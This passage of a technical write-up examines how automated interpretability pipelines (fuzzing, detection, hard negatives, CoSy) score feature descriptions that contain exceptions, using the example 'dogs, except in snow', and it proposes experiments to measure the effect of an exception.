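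In *fuzzing*, the pipeline marks some tokens in each text, and the simulator judges whether they are the ones that activate the unit. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), delphi's original test used 70 texts that activate the feature, with the right tokens marked in 50 and the wrong ones in 20. This test can involve an exclusion only if the unit switches off partway through a text. Other versions mark random tokens in texts that don't activate the unit. They would test "except in snow" only if the mark landed on the word "dog" in a text about snow, which is even rarer than drawing such a text for detection.

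Fuzzing can also be easy to pass without the description. The tests stored on Neuronpedia use excerpts of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code for 1,001 tests. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that took the tests. In the few cases where this rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, so their scores may still reflect the description.

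Short excerpts can also leave out the excluded word. If "snow" appears 20 tokens before "dog", an excerpt with only 8 tokens before "dog" doesn't include it. The unit doesn't activate because of "snow", but the simulator isn't given that word, so it will make the wrong prediction even with the correct description. Delphi records activations on texts of 256 tokens but works with excerpts of 32, so this can happen there as well.

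### When the simulator misreads the exception

Suppose the description "dogs, except in snow" is correct. The table shows its score for four ways of reading it. IoU and correlation are calculated over all 1,000 inputs.

| The simulator expects activation on | IoU | Correlation | Detection, random silent inputs | Detection, silent dogs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs without snow | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
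| all dogs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 99.7% | 50% |
| dogs or snow | 0.66 | 0.79 | 97.2% | 50% |
| only dogs in snow | 0 | −0.02 | 49.7% | 0% |

A simulator that misses the exception in the correct description predicts activation on all dogs. That description then gets the same score as "dogs", so a pipeline that keeps the best-scoring description has no basis for choosing between them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes that future scores take length into account, because shorter descriptions are generally more useful. Such a score would rank "dogs" above the correct description.

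The word "snow" could also make the simulator predict activation on "dogs or snow", which covers 145 inputs. The IoU of the correct description would then fall to 95/145, or 0.66. "Dogs" would still have an IoU of 0.95, so the pipeline would discard the correct description and keep the incomplete one.

This can happen even if the simulator is usually right. Suppose it wrongly expects activation on a share m of the 50 inputs with snow. The correct description then produces 50m false alarms, while "dogs" always produces 5, so the correct description does worse once m exceeds 5/50, or 10%. In general, the limit on m is the share of inputs with B that also contain A. The less often the two concepts occur together, the more reliable the simulator has to be. A strong language model would probably stay below 10% with such a simple sentence, but a small one might not.

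The last row shows a risk for scores based on similarity. Delphi offers one that uses a small model to turn the description and each text into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. It doesn't check the exception separately, so "except in snow" could make the description more similar to texts about snow. Image-text models have this problem with pictures.

Using dogs in snow as the silent test inputs solves most of this problem. If the simulator misreads the exception for a share m of them, the correct description scores 1 − m/2, which is above the 50% for "dogs" unless m is 1. But "anything without snow" would also get a perfect score, because the test would contain no other silent inputs. If half of the silent inputs are random and half are dogs in snow, "dogs" scores 75%, "anything without snow" 76%, and the correct description 100%.

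### When the same model writes and reads

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Oikarinen and Weng advise against using one model for both roles, because an explanation that misuses a concept, or is even written in an unintelligible code, could still score highly if the explainer and simulator interpret it the same way.

If the same image-text model both chooses a description and simulates the unit from it, a description that means the opposite of the truth could score well. Suppose a unit fires only on dogs in snow. A model that ignores the word "without" may choose "a dog without snow" as the phrase that best matches the exemplars. As the simulator, it would match that phrase with dogs in snow again and predict the activations correctly. The description would get an excellent score but mislead readers.

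An ambiguous phrase such as "dogs, not snow" can have the same effect. If the model writes and reads it in the same sense, the score will be perfect, even if a person would understand it in the other sense.

Two different models can still share a weakness. CLIP and SigLIP both tend to ignore "not", so checking one with the other would not expose the error in "a dog without snow". Oikarinen and Weng's own explainer and simulator are both versions of SigLIP, although this matters less for linear explanations, which keep negation outside the text. They also recommend that a simulator predict activations much as a human would. For exceptions, this is easy to check with a few unambiguous sentences.

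Current papers differ in whether the same model writes and reads the descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini Flash as the simulator throughout and as the standard explainer, with GPT-4o mini as an alternative explainer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) has Qwen2.5-32B write descriptions for Mistral Small to read, then swaps the roles.

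### Random and hard silent examples

Most of these pipelines choose non-activating examples at random. Delphi's detection test did so in 2024, although the paper that introduced it says their selection needs refinement. The detection test by van der Ben and colleagues, from July 2026, still compares strongly activating texts with random ones.

Their results also show that small differences in score mean little. They repeated the evaluation with new random draws of activating examples and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature always gets the same score. For detection it was 0.18 in one language model and 0.07 in another, and for simulation it was about zero. A gain of 0.3 points from adding an exception would be indistinguishable from this noise. When they only paraphrased the descriptions,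 fuzzing scores were also unreliable, with values of 0.24 and 0.27. Changing "except in snow" to "unless there is snow" could therefore change a fuzzing score even though the exclusion is the same.

Delisle and Tan test each description with two sets of silent examples. One is random, and the other consists of hard negatives, which they define as silent texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The simulator receives a token with up to 32 preceding tokens and predicts whether the feature fires on that token. The score is the AUC, the share of pairs of one activating and one silent example in which the simulator rates the activating example as more likely to activate the feature.

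For randomly chosen features of standard SAEs, hard negatives lowered the scores in all eight language models. The average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral read them, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when they swapped roles. With random examples, Qwen looks like the better explainer, or Mistral the better simulator, but the difference disappears with hard negatives.

The choice of silent examples can change which SAE seems more interpretable. Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction from a model's activations before training the SAE. For the most important features of GPT-2, with Mistral as the explainer, this raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.715 when the silent examples were random but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 when they were hard.

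These hard negatives are well suited to testing for the exclusions that absorption creates. In the idealised example from the section on absorption, the "starts with S" feature has the decoder direction s, and the feature that replaces it on "short" has the direction s + h. Their cosine similarity is 0.71. If that counts as similar, "short" will be among the hard negatives, and the description "starts with S" will lose points for it.

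A feature with a direction similar to the dog unit's might respond to wolves, and a text about wolves would test only whether "dogs" is the right main concept. The hard negatives would include texts about dogs in snow only if some similar feature fired on them. The lower scores therefore show that many descriptions are too broad or vague to separate similar texts, but not how many lack an exception.

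To test exclusions more directly, a pipeline could collect silent inputs that fit the main concept. It could remove any exception from the description, run the detection test on many silent inputs, and keep those the simulator marks as matching. In the small example, it would have to check about 180 silent inputs for each dog in snow it found, so a keyword search might be a better first step because it takes less compute.

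### Drawing the description

For image units, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turn the description into pictures:

1. An image generator produces 50 pictures from the description. The usual prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the unit's activation is averaged over each picture.
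3. Two scores compare the groups. One is the AUC, here the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control picture. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

This procedure starts with inputs that fit the description, so dogs in snow are more common than in a random sample of silent pictures. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are the control set and 5% of the generated dogs are in snow. "Dogs" then has an AUC of 0.86, and the correct description has 0.905, which is the maximum here because ties with the 95 activating control pictures count as failures. In practice the difference could be smaller, because a close-up of a dog shows little of the background.

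The image generator has to leave out what the description excludes. If a share g of its pictures for "dogs, except in snow" contains snow, that description's AUC is 0.905 · (1 − g). The correct description scores lower than "dogs" once g exceeds 5%, and its AUC is 0 if every picture contains snow.

Image generators often draw what the prompt rules out. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with positive versions. In 8 to 19% of the pairs, depending on the generator, the concept appeared with both prompts, and in another 9 to 25% the negation suppressed it only partly. Most of the other pairs were unclear because the concept was hard to recognise. These figures don't show whether "a dog without snow" produces more snow than plain "a dog", the comparison that matters for CoSy.

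Negated attributes, as in "water that is not blue", cause errors too. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests image generators with 4,800 prompts that require some things and forbid others, including attributes and relations. In 41.5% of the errors, the picture showed something the prompt had forbidden.

Kopf and colleagues didn't test how CoSy handles exclusions. Their benchmark includes INVERT, which can produce formulas with NOT, but they limited its explanations to a single concept. To score "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" with CoSy, someone would first have to turn the formula into a prompt for its image generator, SDXL. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) reports a method that improves how several generators, including SDXL, handle "without" and "no". It would be simpler to generate pictures of water and discard the blue ones.

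Even with a perfect generator, CoSy can't detect an exception that is too broad. "Dogs on a beach" would have the same AUC of 0.905 as "dogs, except in snow". Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this weakness with their *Missing Labels Test*, which removes a random half of the correct labels. The two scores CoSy uses fell for only 53% and 60% of real units. CoSy could therefore reward an explainer for adding unnecessary exceptions, whereas balanced accuracy with random silent inputs discourages even correct ones.

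### Measuring the effect of an exception

No published experiment seems to have scored the same descriptions with and without their exceptions, or compared formulas, weighted sums and sentences on units with known exclusions. The closest is the Extra Labels Test, which adds random extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran it with real broader categories instead, and the results were almost identical. But leaving out an exception is usually a much smaller error than adding random labels or using a broader category.

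Researchers could build suitable units from existing ones. If one unit responds to A with activation a and another responds to B with activation b, then ReLU(a − b) is a unit like the one in the small example. They could choose pairs where B appears in 5%, 20% or 50% of the inputs with A. For each unit, they would give the simulator four descriptions: "A", "A, except with B", the same exception in other words, and "A, except with C", where C has no effect on the unit. The score for the fourth description would show whether the scoring method penalises invented exceptions.

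Researchers could run the same test on the formulas "A" and "A AND NOT B", and on weighted sums with and without B, using labels instead of a simulator. If the sentence with the exception scored lower than "A AND NOT B", the difference would come from how the simulator interpreted the sentence.

The results should be separate for each kind of input, because each kind of error has a different likely cause:

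| Inputs | Wrong prediction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A without B | silent | the simulator applies the exception too widely |
| A and B | fires | the exception is missing, or the simulator overlooks it |
| B without A | fires | the mention of B makes the simulator expect activation |
| Neither | fires | the simulator misunderstands the main concept |

Inputs with both A and B make up 0.5% of the original 1,000, but they would make up a quarter of a test with equal numbers of inputs in each row.
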